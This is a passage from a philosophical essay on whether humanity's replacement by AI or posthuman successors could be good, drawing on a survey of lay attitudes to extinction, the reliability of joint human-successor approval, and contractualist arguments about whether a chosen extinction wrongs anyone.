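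A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), surveyed two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143. In each, between 66 and 70 percent said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10 percent said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it were painless.

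Good successors might remove the first of these reasons by continuing human progress, and a peaceful end would remove the third. The duty to future generations would remain unless the successors counted as future generations. But neither team asked about replacement by AI or posthumans, so it is not clear that people would reason this way. In the utopian version of the earlier experiment, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell from their answers whether they minded losing the people or the culture. Researchers could find out by adding an outcome in which everyone dies but conscious machines keep the culture and reach the same utopia.

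### Whose approval counts?

Such an experiment would show what people think now, but those views might be wrong. People may dislike the successors only for looking strange, or like them only for being charming. The successors' opinion of themselves is no more reliable, since someone may have designed them to be content.

Requiring both the makers and their successors to approve would be an improvement if they tended to make different mistakes. Suppose each group would wrongly approve of a bad future 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve of one only 9 percent of the time. But if the makers have trained the successors to agree with them, the figure stays at 30 percent.

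Joint approval also makes it more likely that a good future will be rejected. If each group wrongly rejects a good future 30 percent of the time, again independently, at least one of them will reject it 51 percent of the time. That risk may be worth accepting when the choice is whether to let humanity end, since people can reconsider a refusal but not an extinction. Requiring joint approval for every change along the way would be a bad rule, because prejudice on either side could block any of them. People and their successors might also both approve of a future that was dreadful for a third group, such as animals.

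Examining the reasons behind the approval would help with some of these problems. Suppose the successors tell people that their children no longer die of cancer. Anyone can see why that is good. Suppose they add that they have got rid of grief and feel much calmer. People might answer that grief is part of loving someone, and ask what has happened to love. If the successors understand the question and can describe how they care for one another, people have learned something. If they don't understand it, they have probably lost something without noticing, as Stapledon's Great Brains had before they studied their captives.

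The successors could question people's objections in the same way. Someone might say that a good future must contain human faces because faces let us see what others feel. The successors might reply that they have a better way to tell what others feel. If the person can then add only that she is used to faces, her objection is a much weaker criticism of the successors' world, though she may still miss faces.

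Because the successors would mourn their own kind, they could understand why people would mourn humanity, even if they did not share that reason or think the world had become worse. People could accept that the successors' lives were good and still regret that none of them were human. Both groups could then agree that the outcome was good and that humanity's end was a real loss.

They might also agree that nobody had done wrong. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. In a passage Torres quotes, Finneron-Burns argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction that has no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. Scheffler's stories suggest that this condition would be hard to meet, because some people would be demoralized to learn that no more children would be born, even if most people had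 chosen extinction.

Reasons are less useful when one group is far more intelligent than the other. Torres points out that no amount of training would enable a dog to understand the stock market, and some of the successors' reasons might be as far beyond us. Patients face a milder version of this problem with surgeons, and they can still judge an operation by its results, such as whether they can walk afterwards. But when the successors have changed what they care about, people can't judge the result without deciding whether the new concerns are better than the old ones.

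People also can't discuss anything with successors who don't exist yet. They can imagine what such beings would say, but they are likely to imagine the answers they want to hear. People and any successors can have a real discussion only while both are alive, which is a reason for them to live alongside each other for a long time before people decide whether to stop having children.
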